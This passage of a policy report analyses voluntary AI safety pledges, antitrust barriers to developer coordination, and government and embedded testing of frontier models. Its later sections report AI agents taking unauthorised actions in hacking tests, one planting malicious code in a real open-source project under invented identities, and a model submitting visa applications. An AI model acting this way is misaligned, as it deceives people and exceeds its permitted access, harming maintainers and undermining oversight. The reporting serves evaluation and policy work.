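| All other signatories (10 companies) | 40.7% |

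Being a large frontier developer seems to matter more to a company's score than the date of signing. Wang and colleagues doubt that the first three rows show companies improving with time after signing, since the first two groups both had more than 15 months before the cut-off. They suggest that the first group's business already fitted the promises better, and the individual scores support them. Six of the seven July signatories are also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, so the two comparisons in the table largely describe the same companies. The seventh, Inflection, signed as early as OpenAI did but scored only 36.7%, well below the September average.

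Scores also varied widely between promises. Companies averaged 17% on protecting model weights, with 11 scoring zero, and 34.4% on rewarding people who report vulnerabilities. The highest average, 92.2%, was for marking AI-generated audio and images, but half of the companies made no such models, and many of them passed by default. The eight that did make them still averaged 83.9%.

The results on information sharing are the most relevant to coordination. All 16 companies had taken the easy step of joining a body where they could share information, the consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Wang and colleagues credited only seven with belonging to a body that actually shared information about risks, mostly for their membership in the Frontier Model Forum. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with government, through agreements that gave the Institute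 access to their models.

A score of zero does not prove that a company broke a commitment, because some points were missed for lack of public information. Apart from the promise of public reporting, the companies never promised to publish what they did, and describing the defences around model weights in detail might help someone steal them. In other respects the scoring was generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms makes child exploitation harder to detect.

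The larger gap in the evidence is that nobody knows what the companies would have done without the pledge. Every company reported its models' capabilities, for example, but companies advertise those anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did and, ideally, which of those things they would not have done otherwise. They also want narrower promises, because several existing ones, such as "advancing privacy", are too vague for anyone to tell whether a company has kept them.

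### The Seoul commitments and the problem of withdrawal

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first and four more joined later. No single country could have passed a law covering them all, because they included American companies as well as Mistral in France, Samsung and Naver in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu in China.

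The central promise, more concrete than anything in the 2023 text, was that each company would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a model's risks become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. If a company could not stay below its thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model. Companies also promised to be open about how they carried this out, except where openness would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. Again there was no inspector and no penalty, and each company chose its own thresholds.

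Because the signatories had promised a specific document by a specific date, outsiders could count how many delivered. In March 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, listed twelve companies with published frameworks, all of them among the pledge's 20 signatories. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before Seoul, so the pledge can explain at most nine. Several of those nine, including Meta's, Microsoft's and Amazon's, came out in the days just before the Paris summit. This timing is some of the best evidence that an endorsed pledge led companies to act, or at least to act sooner. However, eight signatories missed the deadline, and having a framework does not mean that a company follows it.

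Wang and colleagues note that the Frontier Model Forum then examined in its technical reports how companies could put such frameworks into practice. The focal point seems to have worked as intended here, with governments deciding what companies should produce and the industry working out the details.

A company can change a safety framework that it wrote itself. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had included a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that pledge with published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) states the company's motive in its title.

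Anthropic's reasoning fits the collective action model. A pause by one company does little for public safety if less careful rivals carry on. But a promise to pause only when comfortably ahead offers no protection in a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners. Transformer, an AI policy publication, headlined its critical account *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

The revision is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks are intolerable, though Anthropic could reply that it sets the threshold itself. It did not need any government's permission to make the change. Nine months later, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks even though its old pledge no longer required this, so its written promises were a poor guide to both decisions.

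### The White House Accord of 2026

The one-page Accord's full title is "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". President Trump signed it with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, the chip-maker Nvidia and xAI (the White House's later list names SpaceX instead of xAI). Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies had signed the earlier commitments in 2023 and in Seoul.

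The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the four "layers of controls and audits" to which each company committed itself:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
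2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. They accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time.

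The Accord's main advance on the earlier pledges is that an external auditor checks each company, but the company chooses the auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government has not appointed a common auditor and that there is no single testing method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the text does not explain who qualifies as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that helped design its controls, agree a narrow scope with it, receive a favourable report and still fulfil the same promise as a rival that commissioned a far tougher audit.

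Desai runs a company that sells accredited audits of this kind, so she has a commercial interest in strict qualifications, but the problem is real. A developer that can't tell a rigorous audit from a lenient one gains little confidence from a rival's certificate, and that confidence was the main benefit a focal point could provide. She proposes that auditors disclose their commercial relationships, explain their methods and undergo independent quality reviews. Reports should also state what the auditor left out.

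According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, the agreement has no legal force, no penalties, no federal agency to supervise compliance and no government certification. Trump called it "morally binding".

The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* notes that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, could still punish companies that break public promises. In the model, this would add a small expected penalty, *qF*, without any new law. It would work best for promises that anyone can check, such as hiring an auditor, because it would be difficult to prove that a company's controls were not "robust".

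The original text had no deadlines, but the companies accepted some on 3 December, 65 days after the signing. Besides the dates for auditors and minimum standards, the companies agreed to announce by 31 December a process for putting their internal controls in place, CNA reported. The commitment on board review is softer, since each company "will aim to" have its independent board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) cites Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft" to the agreement. In early December the first deadlines were still weeks away, so compliance could not yet be measured.

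Trump also created a task force under four officials, the Super Intelligence Force, which is an overseer of sorts for the Accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Clayton also runs a working group on the Accord with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day window for deciding how government should handle the technology. The window closes around 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the board reviews are due.

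None of this yet makes government a partner in the Accord. Trump's signature doesn't make it one, because all four layers are duties for companies and the government contributes nothing to them. The working group comes closer, but its visible contribution so far, helping to bring the companies together and agreeing dates with them, is still facilitation. Another of the four officials, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, is building a system for labs to warn government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. If government and the labs exchanged such warnings continuously, they would be partners, at least in information sharing.

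In December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI were among the signatories of a further pledge, the Dumfries House Principles. These ten principles for "responsible development" grew out of a meeting with King Charles III. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit concerned with British-American relations, drafted them. Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI have now signed all four sets of commitments. A company gets publicity from a new pledge even if it has not accounted for the previous one.

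### Does endorsement forestall law?

Critics worry that a pledge lets a government look active while it avoids legislating. The Accord gives them some evidence. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, read the Accord as a sign that the United States would stick to self-regulation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting companies police themselves. Stan reported that the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting two weeks later.

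Securing the first voluntary pledges in 2023 did not end the Biden administration's interest in binding rules. A few months later, it issued an executive order that imposed reporting requirements on the most advanced models. A later administration rescinded the order, but nobody undid the pledges. A voluntary commitment can outlast a mandatory one because it requires too little of developers for anyone to bother repealing it.

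Legislators can also draw on pledges when writing laws. According to the Cato Institute, the Accord's combination of internal controls and outside audits resembles some of the proposals in Congress. The signatories have already conceded that such steps may belong in law, which makes it harder for them to claim later that the steps are impossible. Several jurisdictions have since turned similar promises into legal duties.

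Trump rejected calls for a slowdown before the Accord existed, so the Accord probably did not prevent a law that would otherwise have passed. It may have reduced the pressure for one. A pledge is most likely to weaken that pressure when legislators treat the signing as the achievement and never check what followed. An expiry date, or a commitment by the government to review compliance by a certain day, would make it harder for legislators to skip that check.

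### Jawboning

The opposite complaint is that "voluntary" pledges may not be voluntary. Officials can use informal pressure, known as jawboning, to get companies to do what no law requires. Global Network Initiative's *Diffuse and Informal Interventions in AI Development* lists the 2023 commitments and Britain's agreement with developers to test models before release as cases of governments influencing AI companies without formal legislation. Both had safety aims, but a government can use the same methods, threatening regulation or withholding benefits, to make a company change its models for political reasons. A company that gives in has no written rule to challenge, no hearing and often no decision it can appeal.

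The task force's first weeks show how this might happen. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, reported that the task force's first "action" followed an incident in which a model Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications. According to Stan, the task force's leaders warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate late reports, weak fixes or "a failure to take responsibility". The Accord doesn't require companies to notify the government of anything, so it sets no deadline for reports and no consequence for late ones. Andrew Ferguson, one of the officials behind the warning, chairs the FTC, which can investigate the same companies.

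Secrecy makes the pressure harder to judge. The administration had not published its framework for reviewing frontier models. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked for its release so that Congress could draw on it and the public could oversee the reviewers. The Cato Institute welcomes the Accord but complains that it leaves unclear when the government may intervene, on what grounds and with which tools.

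Companies could evidently refuse to sign, since Microsoft and Amazon sent their most prominent figures to the White House and did not. Several signatories had publicly asked for stricter rules than the Accord contains, so it is hard to see them as victims of coercion. Officials also have to be able to argue for safety measures in public. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that officials may try to persuade private companies but may not coerce them into suppressing other people's speech. The ruling concerned speech, and it is an open question how far it would protect a developer from pressure to test or delay a model.

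The objection is a problem for anyone who relies on the shadow of hierarchy, because that shadow works through threats. The danger depends partly on what officials threaten to do. A threat to propose a law leads to a public process in which companies can argue their case, legislators can vote no and courts can review the result. If officials instead threaten to open an unrelated investigation or cancel a contract, they bypass that process, and the company may comply without anyone outside learning why. Governments could reduce the danger by publishing what they ask of companies and by keeping decisions about contracts and investigations away from the officials who negotiate pledges. Ferguson's two jobs make that separation difficult in the case of the Accord.

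## What can a government do to make coordination easier without joining it?

Developers that coordinate on safety could break antitrust law, which bars rivals from colluding at their customers' expense. Reducing that risk is the clearest example of facilitating, because a government can do it without joining a scheme or paying for it.

Developers disagree about whether they need an antitrust waiver to discuss safety. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that the US government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Days later OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company needed no waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google. Those talks seemed to concern cooperation on safety rather than a broader slowdown, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI,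 Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. This matters because the law treats a warning about a jailbreak very differently from a promise to stop training.

### How antitrust law treats agreements between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on the subject, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". As Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains, courts generally judge an agreement between competitors in one of two ways:

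- Under the per se rule, certain kinds of agreement are automatically illegal. The court does not ask whether the agreement did any harm or had a good purpose.
- Under the rule of reason, the court examines the facts and weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. Most US antitrust cases fall under this rule.

The Department of Justice (DOJ) and the FTC both enforce antitrust law, and the DOJ can also bring criminal cases. State attorneys general, businesses and individuals can sue too. Private plaintiffs bring most antitrust suits, and those who win can normally collect three times their losses. A sympathetic administration therefore can't remove the risk just by promising not to prosecute.

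Felstead examines four ways in which a safety scheme could get developers into trouble:

- Output restriction, if they agree to delay models or limit what the models can do.
- Price fixing, if they agree not to sell their safest models below a certain price, even if the aim is to pay for safety research.
- Market allocation, if one developer takes business customers and another takes consumers so that they don't duplicate each other's work.
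- Sharing sensitive information, if a safety discussion reveals release dates or pricing plans.

Developers in a safety scheme can easily avoid agreeing on prices or customers. Avoiding the exchange of sensitive information is harder, since a developer that tests a rival's unreleased model may learn a good deal about the rival's plans.

Felstead thinks joint testing, incident reports and jointly built models for safety research are unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns. If someone challenged them, courts would probably apply the rule of reason and uphold most of them. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* similarly treats technical information about vulnerabilities, malicious uses and defences as relatively safe to share, but discussions of release timing, training investment or the pace of innovation as closer to collusion. Of the three categories in the Frontier Model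 Forum's agreement, capabilities of concern seems the closest to these riskier topics.

Even a developer that expects to win an antitrust case may want to avoid the cost and publicity of an investigation. It is hard to say how much cooperation this fear has prevented. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025 without an exemption, but the tests covered only released models. Antitrust worries may have contributed to that limit, but so may ordinary commercial secrecy. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (April 2026) noted a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to stop Chinese companies from copying their technology.

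### Why an agreed pause is the hardest case

A pause reduces output, which is exactly what the per se rule is meant to stop competitors from agreeing to do. How much legal risk it carries depends on how developers arrange it. Felstead applies the law to four versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers pause when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities:

| Version | Antitrust risk |
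|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Developers sign a contract to pause together | High, because a court may apply the per se rule |
| Each developer signs separately with the same auditor and promises to pause if any developer's model fails | Substantial, though an independent auditor and objective tests could help to justify it |
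| A law requires developers to pause | None for complying with the law |

The second version could solve the collective action problem privately. Suppose the five developers in the model can sign a contract that takes effect only if all of them sign. Each gains 5 if it takes effect and nothing otherwise, so signing makes sense without any subsidy or government penalty. But if signing also brings a 4% chance of losing a lawsuit over damages of 50, which the court triples to 150, the expected cost is 6. That exceeds the gain of 5, so the developers are better off not signing.

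In *AI Pacing Agreements*, the law firm Holland & Knight considers it unlikely that any safety justification could save an agreement that a court saw as purely a restriction on output. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), when it struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding despite the association's claim that the ban protected the public from dangerous work.

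In a 1984 case about college sports, the Supreme Court declined to apply the per se rule because teams have to agree on some restrictions to have any games to sell. Developers could argue that their product also needs shared limits, but the comparison is weak because they already sell advanced AI without them.

Holland & Knight suggests that developers would face less legal risk if they invested jointly in safety research while each set its own timetable. The timetables would have to be independent in practice, because a court could still find an implied agreement if the developers privately understood that everyone would slow down.

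### What protection existing law gives

Agency guidance is the quickest remedy, because the DOJ and FTC can issue it without Congress. In 2014 they published a statement that companies could share technical information about cyber threats without raising much antitrust concern. Guidance describes how the agencies expect to use their powers, and a court may find it persuasive, but it does not stop private plaintiffs or states from suing, and a later administration can change it. An agency can interpret an existing exemption but cannot create a new one, according to Mondaq.

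In December 2024, the US antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The guidelines, issued in 2000, included "safety zones" for collaborations that the agencies presumed lawful. One zone covered competitors with a combined market share of 20% or less, and another covered research collaborations that faced at least three independent rival efforts. Felstead doubts that frontier developers would have met either condition, so simply reinstating the guidelines would not help them much.

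aicentral, in *The “Safety” Cartel*, a critical commentary on the labs' cooperation, reports that the agencies began consulting on replacement guidelines in February 2026 but had not issued any by the time it appeared. In September Stanley Woodward, who heads the DOJ's antitrust division, said that the government was considering an update to the 2014 cyber guidance to cover AI. He offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern, but none had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Within three weeks AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, as Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported.

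Developers can request a business review letter from the DOJ about a specific plan. The department may reply that it does not currently intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to state its intentions. If it says it does not intend to sue, it can still do so later. Felstead suspects that developers have held back from asking because a refusal to state intentions would add to their uncertainty after they had drawn attention to themselves.

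The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 goes further by guaranteeing that courts will judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason. Developers that notify the DOJ and FTC can also limit any damages to the plaintiff's actual losses, and they may be able to recover their legal fees if they win. Joint work on testing methods would probably qualify if the developers had a contract. The Act gives similar protection to organisations that develop technical standards.

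In the earlier example, limiting damages to actual losses would cut the expected legal cost from 6 to 2, and the developers would sign. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of products, so it probably doesn't cover a pause. Felstead proposes an exception for pauses that respond to specific safety triggers, with a time limit and a transparent process that outsiders can review.

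The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts private companies from antitrust law when they exchange cyber threat indicators or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes. The exemption would cover details of an attempt to break into a developer's servers, but probably not a discovery that a model can help someone design a pathogen. The Act may no longer be in force. MeriTalk reported that Congress had extended it only until 30 January 2026 and had left a longer renewal out of that year's defence bill, so a developer would need to confirm that Congress has renewed it since. If it has lapsed, sharing threat information is not automatically illegal, but companies lose their statutory protection and have to rely on the 2014 guidance.

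Section 708 of the Defense Production Act allows the president to consult industry and approve voluntary agreements that help provide for the national defence. Companies that carry out an approved agreement may have a defence against antitrust claims. Felstead mentions this option but leaves it for future research. Such an agreement might cover a pause, since Section 708 is not confined to sharing information, but the president would have to approve it, and Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown.

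A pause faces the same difficulty under European law. Felstead quotes a 2023 EU regulation that treats joint research as most likely to promote progress when the partners contribute complementary skills. The regulation lists "a quicker launch" of new products among the expected benefits for consumers, but a pause would delay launches. A US exemption would not protect developers from European competition law, so an international scheme might need approval in several jurisdictions.

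### The proposed AI exemption

In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the most direct attempt to fill these gaps. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would protect work on six kinds of risk:

- theft or misuse of AI by a hostile state;
- help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons;
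- serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- loss of human ability to oversee or shut down an AI system;
- autonomous self-improvement that could lead to any of these harms;
- certain kinds of unauthorised access to AI systems.

The bill would let companies share information about these risks or help each other address them, as long as they acted in good faith and only for security. They could also agree to delay or limit the training, testing, use or release of AI if they first sent the DOJ a written notice describing the risk and the scope of the restriction. They would not need approval, and the bill sets no waiting period.

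If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they probably met the conditions. The bill allows only an "insubstantial part" of their purpose to be anything other than security. Leading developers could find that difficult to show, since a joint pause may also protect their lead, and an email welcoming the commercial advantage could become evidence against them. Developers might therefore not know whether the exemption covered them until a court decided.

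The attorney general could still ask a court to stop an agreement if the companies failed to prove their case, or if the agreement was likely to increase security risks overall. A pause among careful developers might increase those risks if it let a reckless developer overtake them.

Representative Bob Latta had proposed an earlier version in June as an amendment to the House defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) required notice to the FTC as well as the DOJ. It also withdrew the exemption if either agency determined that the companies were acting in bad faith or "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". The July bill removes that broad power and the FTC's role. It also explicitly protects agreements to delay AI, whereas the June text protected exchanging information to coordinate such delays. The July version would give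 developers more certainty and the agencies less control.

Google supported the July bill in a statement published by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026). Google praised the provisions for sharing threat intelligence and developing standards but did not mention pauses. PolicySoup's *H.R. 9914 (119th)* lists the House version as referred to the Judiciary Committee.

The sponsors also tried to pass an exemption through the annual defence bill. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the bill earlier that year. Bloomberg's source, quoted by Asianet Newsable, said the proposal was part of the bill, but it is unclear whether it stayed in. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, lawmakers were still pushing for changes to the bill at the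 start of December.

Even if the exemption becomes law, it will only allow developers to make agreements. It won't give them a reason to join one, so a developer that gains more by carrying on while its rivals pause would still stay out.

### Help outside antitrust law

Governments can also give developers information they could not easily collect themselves. In June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse in voluntary collaboration with industry (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). On 14 July the White House announced a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to coordinate work on security flaws that AI discovers. A week later Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill that would create a voluntary system for reporting AI safety incidents (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

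A government can run a clearinghouse so that companies don't have to negotiate a separate information-sharing arrangement with every rival. This counts as facilitating until government staff regularly contribute their own intelligence or analysis.

A single meeting can help too, especially when developers are willing to cooperate but none wants to make the first proposal. Officials can set a narrow agenda and keep prices and release plans off it. But their presence does not make an unlawful agreement lawful, so companies would still need legal protection for any pause they agreed to there.

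### The case against an exemption

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. Regulation could keep new competitors out, and an exemption could then let established companies stop competing with each other. He stressed that this was his personal opinion. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI developer Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules behind an antitrust waiver. Lawmakers have expressed similar worries, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

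Companies can also exclude rivals without agreeing on prices. aicentral argues that a company that helps set a safety threshold gains influence over when a competitor's model can pass it. Suppose four large developers agree on a test that costs $50 million to run. The test may be a sensible precaution, but it could also keep a small developer out of the market. Outsiders, and perhaps the large developers themselves, would have trouble telling which it was.

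Jonathan Kanter, who ran the DOJ's antitrust division under President Biden, thinks an exemption is unnecessary. Mondaq quotes him as saying that companies can deliver safe products without coordinating, and that the law already allows legitimate collaboration on safety. His point about the law is persuasive for sharing vulnerabilities and joint testing, but his claim that companies don't need to coordinate is less convincing because it overlooks the collective action problem. Hanley and Rao are suspicious of the request, but they propose a way to structure safety talks.

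The July bill addresses some of the fears about collusion. Companies that receive information must have reasonable controls to limit its use for other purposes, and the information-sharing clause does not permit price fixing, market allocation, boycotts or exchanges of price information. But that list does not apply to the clause on delays. An agreement to delay that also divided up customers would presumably fail the requirement to act exclusively for security, but extending the list to cover delays would make the prohibition explicit.

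The bill does less for small competitors. It does not require developers to let them join an agreement or to consult them about its terms. The DOJ would have to keep notices of pauses secret, so a small developer might never learn why its larger rivals had all delayed their models. The DOJ could instead publish a short summary of each pause that named the participants but left out the technical details, which might describe a dangerous capability that nobody has yet learned to control. The bill also sets no limit on how long a pause can last. Under Felstead's proposed time limit, developers would have to justify an extension, and a court or regulator could then check whether the original danger still existed.

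## What happens when a government joins as a partner?

An antitrust exemption would let developers make a safety agreement, but no developer would know whether the others were keeping to it. A government can help by joining the scheme and checking compliance itself. So far, governments have done this mainly through AI safety institutes, whose staff test new models with the developers' permission.

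Checks that developers trust could help a lot in the version of the collective action model where being careful hurts a developer mainly by letting rivals get ahead. Suppose a developer believes there is a probability *p* that its four rivals will all comply, and that otherwise they will all cheat. Adopting brings it 13 if they comply and −7 if they cheat, for an average of 13*p* − 7(1 − *p*). Staying out brings it 12 if they comply and 0 if they cheat, for an average of 12*p*. Adopting is therefore better only if *p* is above 7/8, or 87.5%. A developer that is 70% sure of its rivals stays out, but if an inspector raises its confidence to 90%, it joins without a subsidy or the threat of a fine.

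### What AI safety institutes do

Britain announced a taskforce on the most advanced models in April 2023 and turned it into an AI Safety Institute that November, the same month the United States announced its own. They are now called the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) groups them with Japan's institute because all three are technical government bodies that concentrate on the safety of advanced AI and have no regulatory powers. Testing models is central to their research, their work on standards and their efforts to bring governments and companies together. The European Union's AI Office also tests models, but it regulates the European AI market too.

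An institute that regularly tests a developer's models counts as a partner under the four-question test. It contributes staff and expertise, and no law compels the developer to take part. But each developer signs its own agreement with the institute, so rivals coordinate only as far as the institute connects them.

### How a voluntary testing agreement works

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that let the US institute test new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. It also renegotiated the earlier agreements to reflect the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House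 pivots toward safety* (2026) said the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under updated memoranda of understanding.

The American and British institutes work in broadly the same way:

1. The developer offers a model, which may be unfinished. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving both institutes access at various stages of development.
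2. The developer decides how much else to provide. CAISI frequently receives models with reduced or no safeguards. Anthropic has also given government testers internal security information and data from its classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests.
3. The institute tests for dangerous abilities, such as help with hacking or with chemical and biological weapons, and tries to get past the safeguards. CAISI can bring in experts from other agencies and test in classified environments.
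4. The developer receives the findings and can fix problems before launch. Government learns what the model can do. The public learns only what the institute or the developer publishes.
5. The developer decides whether to release the model. The institute can advise against it but cannot block or delay it.

Removing safeguards matters because testers learn little about what a model could do for someone with a working jailbreak if it refuses all their dangerous requests. A 2024 forum post, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, criticized an early British test on these grounds. It inferred from Anthropic's silence on the subject that AISI had only shallow access, and warned that users with more time might later find abilities the testers had missed. By contrast, Google DeepMind had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off. Anthropic's silence is weak evidence of shallow access, and by September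 2025 the company was describing much deeper access.

Government institutes have sometimes shared results across borders. AISI shared its findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its American counterpart, and in November 2024 the two institutes released their first joint evaluation.

Rival developers learn much less. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased state-of-the-art models. OpenAI cannot learn from that total whether Google submitted its latest model or fixed what the testers found, so publishing it does little to raise *p*. After each launch, CAISI could publish the model's name, the date testing began and whether the developer had dealt with the main findings. This would give away few secrets, since the model would already be public.

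### What testing found in 2026

A government partner can discover unauthorised behaviour by AI agents, as AISI's work on Claude Mythos 5 shows. Mythos is the version of Anthropic's leading model that allows sensitive cybersecurity and biology research, so Anthropic offers it only to vetted organisations. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents had taken unauthorised actions during hacking tests. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that there were 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, and that Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of them. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented false identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm.

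About 8% of the runs went wrong. They involved at least one model besides Mythos 5, so this is not Mythos 5's failure rate. Customers should not expect the same rate either, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, and it noted that commercial use is different. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to know whether results apply outside the setting of a test. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) also quotes Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, who explains that results become less reliable as testers move from single models to groups of agents.

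The finding still led to changes. Anthropic acknowledged failures in its security controls and the model's behaviour, paused some external hacking evaluations, and tightened containment and monitoring. The test also created a risk, because only an alert maintainer protected a real software project from the agent. An institute that gives agents access to the open internet has to contain them as carefully as a developer would.

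Anthropic launched the next version, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September without first letting AISI test it, although it had given access to similar American organisations. This was the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. In Anthropic's own simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. The company cautioned that these figures do not predict real-world behaviour. The drop may well reflect a real improvement, but Britain had no pre-release test of its own to compare the figures with.

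### Embedded evaluators

An institute usually examines a model, while an embedded evaluator works inside the company and examines how people there build and use the model. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's September 2026 promise to give such evaluators employee-like access. Amodei wanted evaluators to report incidents and assess training processes as well as finished models.

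By late November, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had named a government body as an evaluator. Anthropic had named METR, SecureBio (a biosecurity non-profit) and Faculty (Accenture's specialist AI business). OpenAI had named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR also works with AISI and gives technical help to the European AI Office, but this does not place a government official inside either company. A government could become a partner by seconding institute staff to the embedded teams. For now, the companies govern the evaluations themselves, with encouragement from the White House through the Accord.

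The companies and evaluators first had to settle who would control publication. Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish key findings without editorial control. Yet as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic disputed that it had sought strict control in all its talks, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over whole reports.

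Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* sets out three tiers:

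| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio) | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Third (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

METR can tell the public that it considers a redaction unjustified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. This makes it riskier for Anthropic to hide an awkward finding by labelling it a trade secret.

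OpenAI's agreements, signed on 16 November, are narrower. A six-person team from Apollo has four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR is studying misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Transluce is spending six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire is analysing what happens inside models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

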